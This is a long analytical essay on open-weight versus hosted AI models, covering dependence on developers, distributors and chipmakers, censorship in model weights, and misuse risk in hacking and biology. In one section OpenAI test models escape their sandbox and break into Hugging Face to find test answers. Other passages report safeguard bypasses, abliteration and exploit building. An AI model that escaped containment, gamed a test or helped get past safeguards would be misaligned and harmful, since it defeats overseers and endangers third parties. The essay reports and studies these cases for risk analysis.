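One ranking, from the testing platform Arena, comes closer to daily life because it uses more than 17,500 long sessions in which people gave agents real tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open model but only 13th overall, according to 凤凰网's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026), a Chinese news report. It scored 7.7% on a measure of praise against complaints, up from 1.3% for Kimi K3, and 3.9% on a measure of whether users confirmed that the job was finished, up from 3.8%. Users seem to have liked the newer model a lot more without getting many more tasks done.

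A better study would ask several hundred people in ordinary jobs to save everything they asked an AI to do over two weeks. Researchers could then draw 1,000 of these tasks at random and give each one to a model that fits on a laptop, the best open model on a rented server, and the best closed model. The people who set the tasks would judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and record how many minutes they spent correcting each one. If the laptop model completed 70% of the tasks, as Hegghammer guessed, the margin of error would be about three percentage points.

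The most useful result would be the share of tasks that only the closed model could do. The researchers should also count how often users accepted a wrong answer because it looked right. If the laptop model failed at 30% of tasks but its failures were obvious, people could send those tasks to a hosted model and do the rest on their laptops. Even a 5% failure rate could be too high for a nurse checking a dose if the failures were hard to spot.

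## Whom do local users still depend on?

The programmer darkink can run a model in a coffee shop with the Wi-Fi switched off. But a company trained that model, a website distributed it, a group of programmers wrote the software that loads it, and another company made the chip. If any of them can still control the user, running a model locally has only moved power around. Any control they have depends mostly on whether the user already has a working copy or needs the next version.

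| Link in the chain | Who holds it | Power over a user with a working copy | Power over a user who needs the next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers such as Alibaba, Moonshot and Meta | Only through the licence and whatever they trained into the weights | They can stop publishing, or publish weaker models |
| Distribution | Mainly Hugging Face | None | It can remove a model or limit who downloads it |
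| File format and software | The maintainers of llama.cpp and similar programs | None, unless the user installs an update | They can support a new model late, badly or only on some chips |
| Chips | Nvidia, Apple, AMD, Intel and others | They can stop updating the software that runs the chip | They can raise prices or sell mainly to data centres |

### The program underneath

Georgi Gerganov started llama.cpp in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA on ordinary processors, because Meta's own code was written for Nvidia graphics cards. Popular apps such as Ollama and LM Studio now rely on it. In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) studied who maintains it. They collected the 7,681 changes the project accepted up to March 2026 and used the files each one touched to classify it as concerning a chip, a model or something else. They identified contributors' employers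 from email addresses and profiles, and read company announcements and programmers' blogs to learn why people contributed.

Individuals wrote about 65% of the accepted changes in the project's early months but only about 30% by 2026, as companies and the core team took on more of the work. The companies that develop the models do very little of it. Among the 69 model families with at least five accepted changes, the typical developer had contributed none, and developers together contributed 6.7%. The core team contributed 34.4%, and people whose employers the researchers couldn't identify contributed 30.2%. So how soon a laptop can run a new model depends largely on people its developer doesn't pay.

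Chipmakers take more interest. The code for Nvidia's chips had received about 800 changes, nearly twice as many as the code for Apple's, though Nvidia's own engineers wrote only a minority of them. Nvidia put more effort into Vulkan, an open standard that works on graphics chips of any make. Its share of the Vulkan changes rose from almost nothing to about half by 2026. One of these changes used a feature that only Nvidia's hardware has, and another contributor asked whether a version for other hardware could follow.

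In February 2026, Gerganov and the core llama.cpp team became employees of Hugging Face. Hugging Face staff had already written the script that converts models to GGUF, the file format llama.cpp loads. Lee and colleagues conclude that local AI lets more people take part while giving a few companies control over which models are easy to find and run.

Their figures show who does the work, but not that anyone has abused the position. The code's licence still lets anyone copy it and continue without Hugging Face. But a rival team would have a lot to maintain, because the program supports 17 kinds of hardware and 104 model families.

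The researchers propose three remedies. The Federal Trade Commission would map who depends on which formats and default settings, using its power to demand information from companies. Developers of models above a certain size would have to supply conversion scripts and tested code for at least one kind of chip other than Nvidia's. The government would pay for maintenance through a programme like one the National Science Foundation already runs for open-source software.

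The rule for developers directly targets the 6.7% figure, but American regulators would struggle to apply it to Chinese companies, which designed more of the supported models than any other group. It might also give developers another reason to keep their weights private. Public funding looks more promising, partly because the job is small. The typical model family needed only five accepted changes.

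### Nvidia's plan to buy Hugging Face

Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion but does not own it yet. Huang announced the agreement on 3 September in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the purchase still needed regulators' approval. The US Justice Department has been asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point and a way to hurt rivals, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026).

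The agreement is still a reversal for Hugging Face, which turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025 because its founders wanted the site to stay independent (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face's earlier investors included Nvidia, Google, Amazon, Intel and AMD, and Lee and colleagues thought the site's influence depended on competitors being able to treat it as neutral.

Huang promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told CNBC that it would remain "independently neutral" inside Nvidia, DW reported. *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, a post on the blog of the technology company noze, points out that Nvidia made these promises in a blog post, and that Hugging Face's download software uses the site's address by default. A programmer can change the address, but most people don't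 change defaults.

If the purchase goes through, Nvidia will be involved in all four links. It makes the chips and has published more than 500 models, and it would own the site and employ llama.cpp's core team. It would have little reason to shut the site, because people who run their own models buy chips. Favouritism towards its own chips seems a likelier danger. New models might run well on Nvidia's cards at release but on AMD's only a month later. That would block nobody, but it would influence which cards people bought next.

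### Restrictions inside the weights

Local users still depend on the developers who decided what their model learned, even though those developers can't change a downloaded copy. Researchers have studied this influence most closely in Chinese models, because China requires public AI services to "adhere to the core socialist values".

Some of the censorship happens on the host's servers, so it doesn't affect people who run the model locally. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers sent 646 politically sensitive topics to DeepSeek's R1 through the company's API in early 2025. In one example, the service returned an error message instead of an answer.

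Other restrictions are in the model's weights. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1 still censors its replies when people run it privately. The paper's dataset contains about 10,000 English questions that R1 censored but three other models did not flag as unsafe. R1 refused outright to answer only 2.7% of them. For the rest, it skipped its usual reasoning and praised China or repeated its official position, so a user who didn't know the subject might mistake the reply for a real answer.

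Those questions don't measure how often R1 censors, because the researchers chose them for being censored. For a fairer measure, they asked it 30 new questions on each of 96 topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics. The topics came largely from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, so the rate for ordinary questions about China would be lower.

How much a model censors also depends on the language of the question. When the researchers translated the original questions, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The American standards institute NIST found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a later Chinese model, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. A user could therefore test a model thoroughly in English and still miss most of its censorship.

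### What modification changes

DeepSeek also distilled R1 into six smaller models, which it published. When Naseh and colleagues ran these on their own hardware, none censored more than 0.3% of the questions. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model distilled from it described the evidence.

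The American company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics. The retrained model, R1-1776, showed none of the censorship patterns the researchers looked for on any of their questions, but this didn't make it reliable. The researchers had also found a way to get full answers from the original R1, and in 58% of comparisons, GPT-4.1 rated those answers as more accurate than R1-1776's.

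Retraining can add restrictions just as easily. The team trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The retrained model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its scores in mathematics and science changed little. Someone who downloads a modified model depends on whoever modified it as well as on the original developer.

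Many people download "abliterated" models, which have been altered to remove the internal pattern that triggers refusals. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) compared two such models with their originals on a single gaming graphics card. The models judged pairs of opposing statements, mostly about Taiwan, in English, traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan) and simplified Chinese (used in mainland China), and also answered open questions.

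The original Qwen model refused to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown 23 of 27 times, and the abliterated version never refused. But its answers on Taiwan still largely followed the original's. It agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China with a probability of 77% in traditional characters, 98% in simplified characters and 80% in English.

The other original model came from Nvidia, an American company. Its answers agreed with the same statement 91% of the time in simplified characters and 6% in traditional ones. Ko suspects that the text models learn from is at least part of the cause. In 740,000 Chinese web documents, Beijing's terms appeared 3.7 times as often in passages about Taiwan in simplified characters as in those in traditional characters. So users who choose an American developer's model may still get Chinese official positions.

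Ko sits in Taiwan's parliament and scored the models by their agreement with Taiwan's constitutional position, so the scores measure support for one side of a dispute. The count of refusals doesn't depend on that choice. The simplest and most effective change in the study was a four-sentence system prompt, which made the abliterated Qwen agree almost completely with Taiwan's position. However, the prompt stated the facts that the test asked about, so a user can correct a model this way only if she already knows where it is wrong.

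In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) looked for corrections that don't require this knowledge. They tested two Qwen3 models on 90 questions that tended to produce false answers. The models sometimes answered correctly, which suggests that they had learned the facts and then learned to hide them. Training them to be honest about unrelated subjects was among the most effective methods, though no method removed every falsehood. The models were also nearly as good as an uncensored model at spotting their own false answers, so an owner could have a model check its own replies.

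Some effects would be harder to notice than a strange answer about Tiananmen. Just Security cites a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that politically sensitive prompts made R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws. A programmer building a website for a Tibetan charity might never realize that the subject had made such flaws more likely.

### What a saved copy is worth

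Nobody can recall a downloaded copy of a model, and its owner can examine it in ways a host's customer can't. Ko took a digital fingerprint of every block of weights in the original and abliterated models, and found that 100 of 843 blocks had changed in the Nvidia model and 144 of 1,223 in Qwen. The fingerprints showed where the changes were and that the rest of the model was intact, but not what the changes did. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that outsiders can't tell which of a hosted model's restrictions are in the weights and which are in filters around the model.

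A saved copy also gives its owner time. If every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow, local users would lose nothing that day, but they would gradually fall behind. With the best open models about four months behind closed ones, after t months without a new release the gap would be

4 + t months,

assuming closed models kept improving at the same pace. After a year it would be 16 months, long enough to worry a company defending its computers against attackers with newer models.

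The owner should save the software along with the weights, since a later version might drop support for an old model. She also needs a working computer. If she has all three, the companies she depends on have much less power over her than a host has over its customers. They can't take away the model she has, though they can deny her improvements, which matter a good deal in a field moving this fast.

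### Training without a data centre

If companies stopped publishing weights, volunteers could try to train their own models on computers around the world. The main difficulty is communication. Thousands of chips in a data centre exchange results over very fast connections, while home internet is slow and people switch their machines off.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the 72-billion-weight model trained over the internet in March. Anyone with suitable machines could help train it, whereas the earlier similar projects INTELLECT-1 (10 billion weights) and Psyche Consilience (40 billion) admitted only approved participants. Covenant's model performed about as well as some models trained in ordinary data centres, including Llama models with 7 billion and 70 billion weights. Those sizes match Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, so the comparison suggests a lag of well over two years.

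*Agora* (2026), from Pluralis Research, reports a run that comes closer to volunteers training a model at home. Over 40 days, 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. Machines joined and left throughout the run.

A common rule of thumb puts the number of calculations in training at six for each weight and token. For the Pluralis model, that gives

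6 × 8.6 billion × 500 billion ≈ 2.6 × 10²².

Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion weights for each token. If a model like that needed 30 trillion tokens of training, the total would be

6 × 104 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵,

or about 700 times as much. Volunteers would need well over 200,000 similar machines to finish in 40 days, even if coordinating them cost nothing.

Coordinating training across separate machines can make a model learn worse if the network is slow. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) split a small text model into blocks that separate machines can train independently, so that each machine needs only a few gigabytes of memory. In their simulation of a slow network, the model learned as well as usual when 86% of the updates arrived on time, but much worse when fewer than about 60% did. A very large model may behave differently.

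Pluralis designed its system so that no participant ever holds all the weights, which lets contributors own the model together and earn money from it. But people can't run a model at home without all its weights. A model trained this way could be independent of any single company yet available only through a network, which would bring back some of the dependence that local users wanted to escape. The training run also relied on FineWeb-Edu, a text collection that Hugging Face compiled, and on chips that participants had to buy from suppliers.

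For now, then, scattered training offers insurance against losing all new open models. It can't replace the companies that supply the best ones.

### How to tell whether the supply is secure

*Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that publish highly capable open-weight models. If one stopped, users could turn to the others, but the Chinese government could restrict them all at once. Developers could also stop publishing weights for business reasons. According to a Stanford HAI brief, Baidu pursued closed models before it began publishing weights, and it could change its strategy again.

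Researchers could test how much open models depend on any one company or country by removing each in turn from the record of releases and measuring how far the best remaining open model trails the leading models. A ban by Beijing on releasing open models would be an inconvenience if removing Chinese models widened the gap from four months to five, but if the gap grew to a year, open models would depend on Beijing's permission. Researchers would need to use one measure throughout, because estimates of the gap vary. A US government evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

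For distribution, somebody could count how many of the most popular models are also available, with matching fingerprints, from sites that Hugging Face doesn't own. For software, they could measure the delay between a model's release and the day it runs properly on Nvidia, AMD and Apple chips. Recording those delays now would give regulators a baseline if Nvidia completes its purchase.

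## Do central controls prevent harm?

Nobody can withdraw a saved copy of a model. This protects users if their supplier stops offering the model, but it also lets criminals keep using it. How much a copy helps a criminal depends on what he could have done without it, since he might have got the same help from a hosted model, an older open model or a textbook.

### Marginal risk

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define marginal risk as the extent to which a release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. Defenders can use a new model too, so a fair calculation subtracts the harm they prevent with it:

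marginal risk = extra harm by attackers − extra harm prevented by defenders,

where "extra" means that it would not have happened without the release. If a model only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere, both terms are small. Tse and colleagues complain that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available.

How much risk an open model appears to add depends heavily on what it is compared with. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers compared it with three open models and with a version of the closed model o3 that lacked the usual refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) uses this version of o3 to represent the most an attacker could get from a hosted model by tricking it or splitting a harmful job into harmless-looking requests. The comparison leaves out the effect of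 hosts' filters and bans. If those stop many attackers, an open model adds more risk than the comparison implies.

Small increases in risk can also add up. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5%, it rises by 63% overall, though no single release looks alarming. A developer who compares a new model only with last month's open models will miss the overall increase.

### What hosts have caught

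Hosts can report on misuse because they see the requests. In November 2025 one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, leaving only the critical decisions to people. Bengio and colleagues also cite an attacker who relied heavily on Claude to write malware, and a group of accounts used in an attempt to produce material for a covert influence campaign.

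The clearest example of central controls preventing harm involves an experimental kind of malware that Google found. While running, the malware requests new code from an AI service to help it evade antivirus software. It loses this ability when the service suspends the attacker's account. The attacker could avoid the suspension by running an open-weight model on a rented server, which somebody would then have to find and shut down.

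These reports cover only the cases that companies caught and chose to publish. More bans could mean more attackers, better detection or stricter rules, and a banned attacker may finish the job elsewhere. Auditors could estimate how much a host misses by running test accounts that imitate attackers. If the host closed 120 of 200 such accounts, its detection rate would be 60%, and 1,000 real bans would suggest about

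1,000 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1,667

real attackers. The estimate would be too low if real attackers hid better than the auditors did.

Evidence from attackers' own records is less favorable to hosts. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, describes prompt logs that Cisco's security researchers collected from attackers' computers running programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Most of the attackers got the models to comply without sophisticated tricks, often just by claiming to have permission. One switched from a model that refused to an uncensored one and finished the job. In another case, a model objected to an attacker's preparations to flood websites with traffic, but only after the tools were ready. Skilled users built sophisticated programs, while novices ended up with crude ones they couldn't improve.

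Cisco could study only people who left logs, and anyone who gave up after the first refusal would have left little to find. So the logs show that safeguards often fail against people who persist, but not how many people safeguards deter.

Anthropic's own tests were more favourable to hosting. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques didn't work against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's. The two sets of findings don't necessarily conflict, because Cisco's logs covered several companies' models and safeguards differ between them.

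Bans can make imperfect filters more useful. According to an *International AI Safety Report* (2025) update, skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same chance p of working, then

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5, so p ≈ 6.7%.

A host that closed an attacker's account after three attempts would cut the chance of success from 50% to about 19%. This estimate is rough because attackers learn from their failures, and a ban does little if the attacker can open another account.

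### A break-in by OpenAI's own models

Filters and bans restrain a host's customers, but the host's researchers can switch them off. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a set of problems called ExploitGym. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and turned off the classifiers that apply to customers. The models ran in an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a program for fetching software packages.

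According to OpenAI (2026), the models then found a previously unknown flaw in that program and moved through the company's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They guessed that Hugging Face might have solutions to the test, and used stolen credentials and more unknown flaws to get into its production database. They also used four accounts on other services, including one to relay traffic and one to store data.

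OpenAI concluded that the models had gone to extreme lengths to solve the test. When it reviewed its other tests, it found that its models had got into a few more outside accounts, but it found nothing as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. It also asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved.

The break-in shows that a dangerous model can do harm even when its weights are private. The most capable models exist inside a few laboratories, sometimes without safeguards, before any customer can use them. Outsiders also depend on the laboratory to explain what happened. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it didn't know which model was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models five days later.

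It doesn't follow that publishing the weights would have been safer. OpenAI was able to deactivate and encrypt its unreleased model, which it couldn't have done with copies on other people's machines. Developers of open models also have to test them for hacking skill, and their tests can go wrong in the same way. Suppose each laboratory with such a model had a 5% chance of an escape in a given year. With five laboratories, the chance of at least one escape would be

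1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%,

and with twenty it would be 64%. Spreading the ability to more laboratories would reduce dependence on any one of them but create more places for an accident. The break-in is better evidence for outside inspection of laboratories than for either open or closed weights.

Hosting also no longer prevents misuse if someone steals the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but cited research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers.

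### Why Hugging Face used an open model

Hugging Face's defenders also used AI. The company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. Staff then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the attackers had done. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried hosted models, which refused because the logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code.

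So the staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. It helped them reconstruct the sequence of events, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes the odd result that an American model attacked an American company and a Chinese one helped defend it.

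This benefit belongs in the second term of the marginal-risk sum. Its size depends on what else Hugging Face could have done. OpenAI later added the company to a programme that loosens safeguards for vetted defenders, so a hosted model might do the same analysis in another attack. But staff would still have to send sensitive records from the break-in to the model's host.

Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and check it before they need it. That is sensible advice for a company with its own servers and security staff, but a small clinic would probably have to hire someone who had already prepared such a model.

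### Open models in cyberattacks

People can remove the safeguards from a downloadable model, so government testers focus on what the model can do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking problems and a longer exercise called "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. Its 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short problems and from nearly seven months earlier on the exercise.

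Progress after that was quick. In July, a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) tested the open-weight Kimi K3 on the same network.

| Result | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Best American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | not given | 1 | 6 or 7 |
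| Exploits that gave full control, out of 41 flaws | not given | 0 | 20 on average |

The testers had turned off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so the last column shows what those models can do, not what an ordinary customer can get from them. The network also had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. One success in ten attempts may be enough for an attacker if the other nine go unnoticed, but on a guarded network the first failure might alert somebody.

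AISI also found that an attempt with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, compared with $85 for the closed models it matched. Price matters to marginal risk because a cheaper attack can be profitable even against victims who have little to steal.

GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap further. Z.ai delayed releasing its weights by two weeks in August because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April had given selected defenders a head start of nearly five months. They used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. This is probably the best evidence that controlled release does some good. It would be stronger if we knew how many of those flaws programmers had fixed, and how many users had installed the fixes, by the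 time GLM-5.3 came out.

The most worrying test of GLM-5.3 involved the patch gap, the period between publishing a security fix and delivering it to users. Open-source projects such as Firefox publish their code changes, so an attacker can study a fix and work out the flaw it repairs. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 this task in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. For about $1,000 of computing, the model produced a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything.

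The attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop and worked on all six Firefox releases from 17 September to 26 October, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian report on the experiment. Mozilla fixed the vulnerability in the next release after the researchers warned it. A similar attempt on Chrome failed despite about $100,000 of computing.

If attackers can build an exploit in two days and the fix takes 14 days to reach users, they have 12 days to use the exploit. Delivering the fix within two days would remove that opportunity, whatever model the attackers had. The experiment proves that an open model can do serious harm, but how much harm the model adds depends on what a skilled person, or a hosted model with its safeguards on, could have done with the same published fixes.

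Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that an accidental release of Mythos's weights in April would have been more or less fine, because GLM-5.3 had reached similar ability and there was little public evidence of new kinds of harm more than a month after its release. After "Black October", a rush of critical flaws in widely used software, he largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) but admitted to being nervous. He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. An attacker using the Firefox exploit, for instance, still has to get people to visit the page.

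Black October doesn't settle the dispute. Defenders disclose flaws when they find them, so a rise in disclosures can mean the defence is working. Attackers could also have used hosted models. Older figures have the same problem. Bengio and colleagues cite a 92.7% increase in the data ten major ransomware groups stole, but judge that AI's role in such thefts was limited and probably secondary to other causes.

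Investigators could get better evidence by taking a random sample of serious intrusions, recovering the attackers' logs where possible and recording which models they used, as Cisco did with its less systematic collection. If most attackers used hosted models, restricting open ones would prevent little harm at present. If many turned to an open model after a host refused them, hosts would be blocking some harmful uses that open models then allowed.

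A controlled trial could measure the effect of a single release. Researchers would randomly assign security testers to attack a well-defended network using a safeguarded hosted model, the previous best open model or the new one. Other teams would defend the network using one of the same three models. Suppose the new model raised the attackers' success rate from 20% to 30% against defenders who didn't have it, but only to 22% against defenders who did. The marginal risk would then be ten percentage points until defenders adopted the new model, and two afterwards.

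### Biology

The evidence on biology comes almost entirely from tests, because researchers have too few real attacks to study. Models do well on the written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts in one study at solving problems with virology procedures, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now beat PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work.

In 2025, open models were already close to closed ones on tests of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. Gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and other leading open models did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. Publishing gpt-oss-120b therefore seems to have added little to what people could already download.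 These scores don't measure how much the open models had added together.

Hosted models seem to block more biology questions than models run by their users. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. But the test didn't check whether the answers were correct, and a detailed wrong answer might not help an attacker.

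Making a weapon takes equipment, restricted materials and laboratory skill as well as knowledge, so a model's high score on written questions may not translate into danger. Uplift studies try to measure the danger by comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Early ones found little or no effect, though they were small and used weaker models. A more recent study found that models without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks meant to stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Legal restrictions make realistic experiments hard to run, so researchers often use substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

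Specialised biological AI tools could also help an attacker. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which 23% of the most capable tools had high potential for misuse and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about 14% of the most capable tools were both. Another survey, of 375 tools, found that only 3% had any safeguards. If an attacker could use these tools without a language model, withholding the language model would prevent less harm. But AI agents can now operate such tools for people who don't know how, so an open language model could make the existing tools more dangerous.

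The balance between attack and defence is probably different in biology than in hacking. Mozilla could close a hole in Firefox with one update, while a vaccine takes years in the best case, as Amodei argues. Biology also has fewer defenders, and a host can vet a few hundred laboratories more easily than every business that needs to protect its computers, so open weights may add less to biological defence than to cyber defence. These are reasons to accept stricter controls in biology on weaker evidence, as long as scientists have a workable way to get access.

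Companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, which would stop some biological attacks whether the attacker had used Claude, an open model or a library. If every supplier did this well, a new open model would add less risk.

A larger uplift study would help most. Researchers could give beginners a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills, and assign them at random to use the internet alone, a hosted model with safeguards, or an open model without them. The difference between the last two groups would estimate what the host's safeguards prevent. To detect a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%, the usual formula gives

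7.84 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 196

people in each group, where 7.84 is the factor for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the standard level of significance. A study with 20 people in each group could easily miss a doubling of the success rate. Researchers would have to repeat the study as models improved, and add a group with the previous open model to find out what each release contributed.

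### Safeguards that survive a download

Choosing between hosting a model and publishing it would be easier if a developer could leave dangerous knowledge out of the weights. Filtering the training data is the simplest way to try. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that filtering resists hostile retraining ten times as effectively as defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

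Most filters drop whole documents, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested filtering individual tokens. The researchers trained models of several sizes on data filtered to remove medical content. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained on the filtered data would have needed 7,000 times as much computing to match the medical text prediction of a model trained on everything. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because the dangerous models are large.

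Developers already filter hazardous material out of training data. OpenAI did so for its open models, especially for material on biological threats, Fortune (2025) reported. Yet one of those models, gpt-oss-120b, came within 1.2 points of the company's best closed model on biology troubleshooting. This suggests that filtering can leave a lot of related knowledge in a model, though the comparison is imperfect because OpenAI used the same filter on at least one of its closed models.

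A filter also removes the knowledge for everybody. Anthropic explains that a developer that wanted one version with advanced virology for approved laboratories and another without it would have to train the model twice. Anthropic and AE Studio, a research company, have developed a method called GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules) that needs only one training run (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*).

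GRAM adds small groups of artificial neurons, called modules, to each layer of the network, with one module for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to make predictions. The training software then updates the module more often than the general weights, which it sometimes freezes entirely, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. After training, the developer can delete the module and most of that knowledge with it. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model, because the developer can keep or delete each module.

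The researchers first tried this on two million short children's stories sorted into 48 topics. After they deleted the module for a topic, the model predicted stories on that topic almost exactly as badly as a model that had never seen any. They then trained models with 800 million weights on ordinary text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting the modules worked nearly as well as filtering those subjects out of the training data, and the knowledge stayed hard to recover when the researchers retrained the models on the removed subjects. A method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model did much worse, because retraining brought nearly all of it back.

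GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels, which matters because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly. A filter lets unlabelled virology texts through, and the whole model learns from them. With GRAM, the virology module still absorbed much of that material, so deleting the module removed it.

In principle, a developer could publish the weights without the virology module and host the full model for vetted laboratories. Users could keep and change the published model, but nobody could switch the module back on because it wouldn't be in the file. Users could still give the model a virology textbook to read, which is also a known weakness of filtering.

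The method is far from being used on the models people worry about. The largest GRAM model had 5 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic has not applied the method to its commercial models, and the researchers have yet to work out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions. They also measured how well models predict text on a subject, not whether anyone could use them to do harm. On the removed subjects, larger GRAM models fell further behind unrestricted models of the same size, but they were still better than smaller GRAM models.

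Hacking may be harder to isolate than virology, since attackers and defenders share so much knowledge. GRAM separated texts about cybersecurity from other texts, but a model with 800 million weights is too weak to show whether the method can separate the ability to attack software from the ability to write it. To find out, researchers would have to train a much larger model, delete the cybersecurity module and give outside teams the weights and a fixed budget. If the teams couldn't restore the model's hacking ability more cheaply than they could add it to another open model, publishing the weights would add little risk of hacking. The model would also have to remain good at ordinary programming, or few people would choose it over one that could still hack.

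## Does the history of the internet support the argument?

Large language models have been in wide use for only about four years, so people who argue about who should control them often turn to the internet, which has a longer record. Advocates of user control point to its early decades, when anyone could start a new service without asking permission. People who expect company-hosted models to win point to the later period, when a few companies came to run most of the services people use. How much we can learn about AI from either period depends on why the internet began open and why control later became concentrated.

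### Common rules for independent networks

In 1972 Robert Kahn joined DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, and started planning how to connect networks that worked in different ways. One was the ARPANET, which linked computers at universities and laboratories, and others would use radio or satellites. *A Brief History of the Internet* (Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, 1999) calls his solution open architecture. Each network's builders could design it as they liked, provided it could exchange data with the others under common rules. Kahn worked out those rules with Vint Cerf.

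The rules became known as TCP/IP. A computer splits a message into packets, and IP gets each packet to the right address across the networks in between. TCP runs on the two computers at the ends, where it puts the packets in order and has any missing ones sent again. The ARPANET's earlier rules had relied on the network for reliability, so a program could stop if a packet was lost. Kahn couldn't accept that because a radio link may fail, for example when someone goes into a tunnel.

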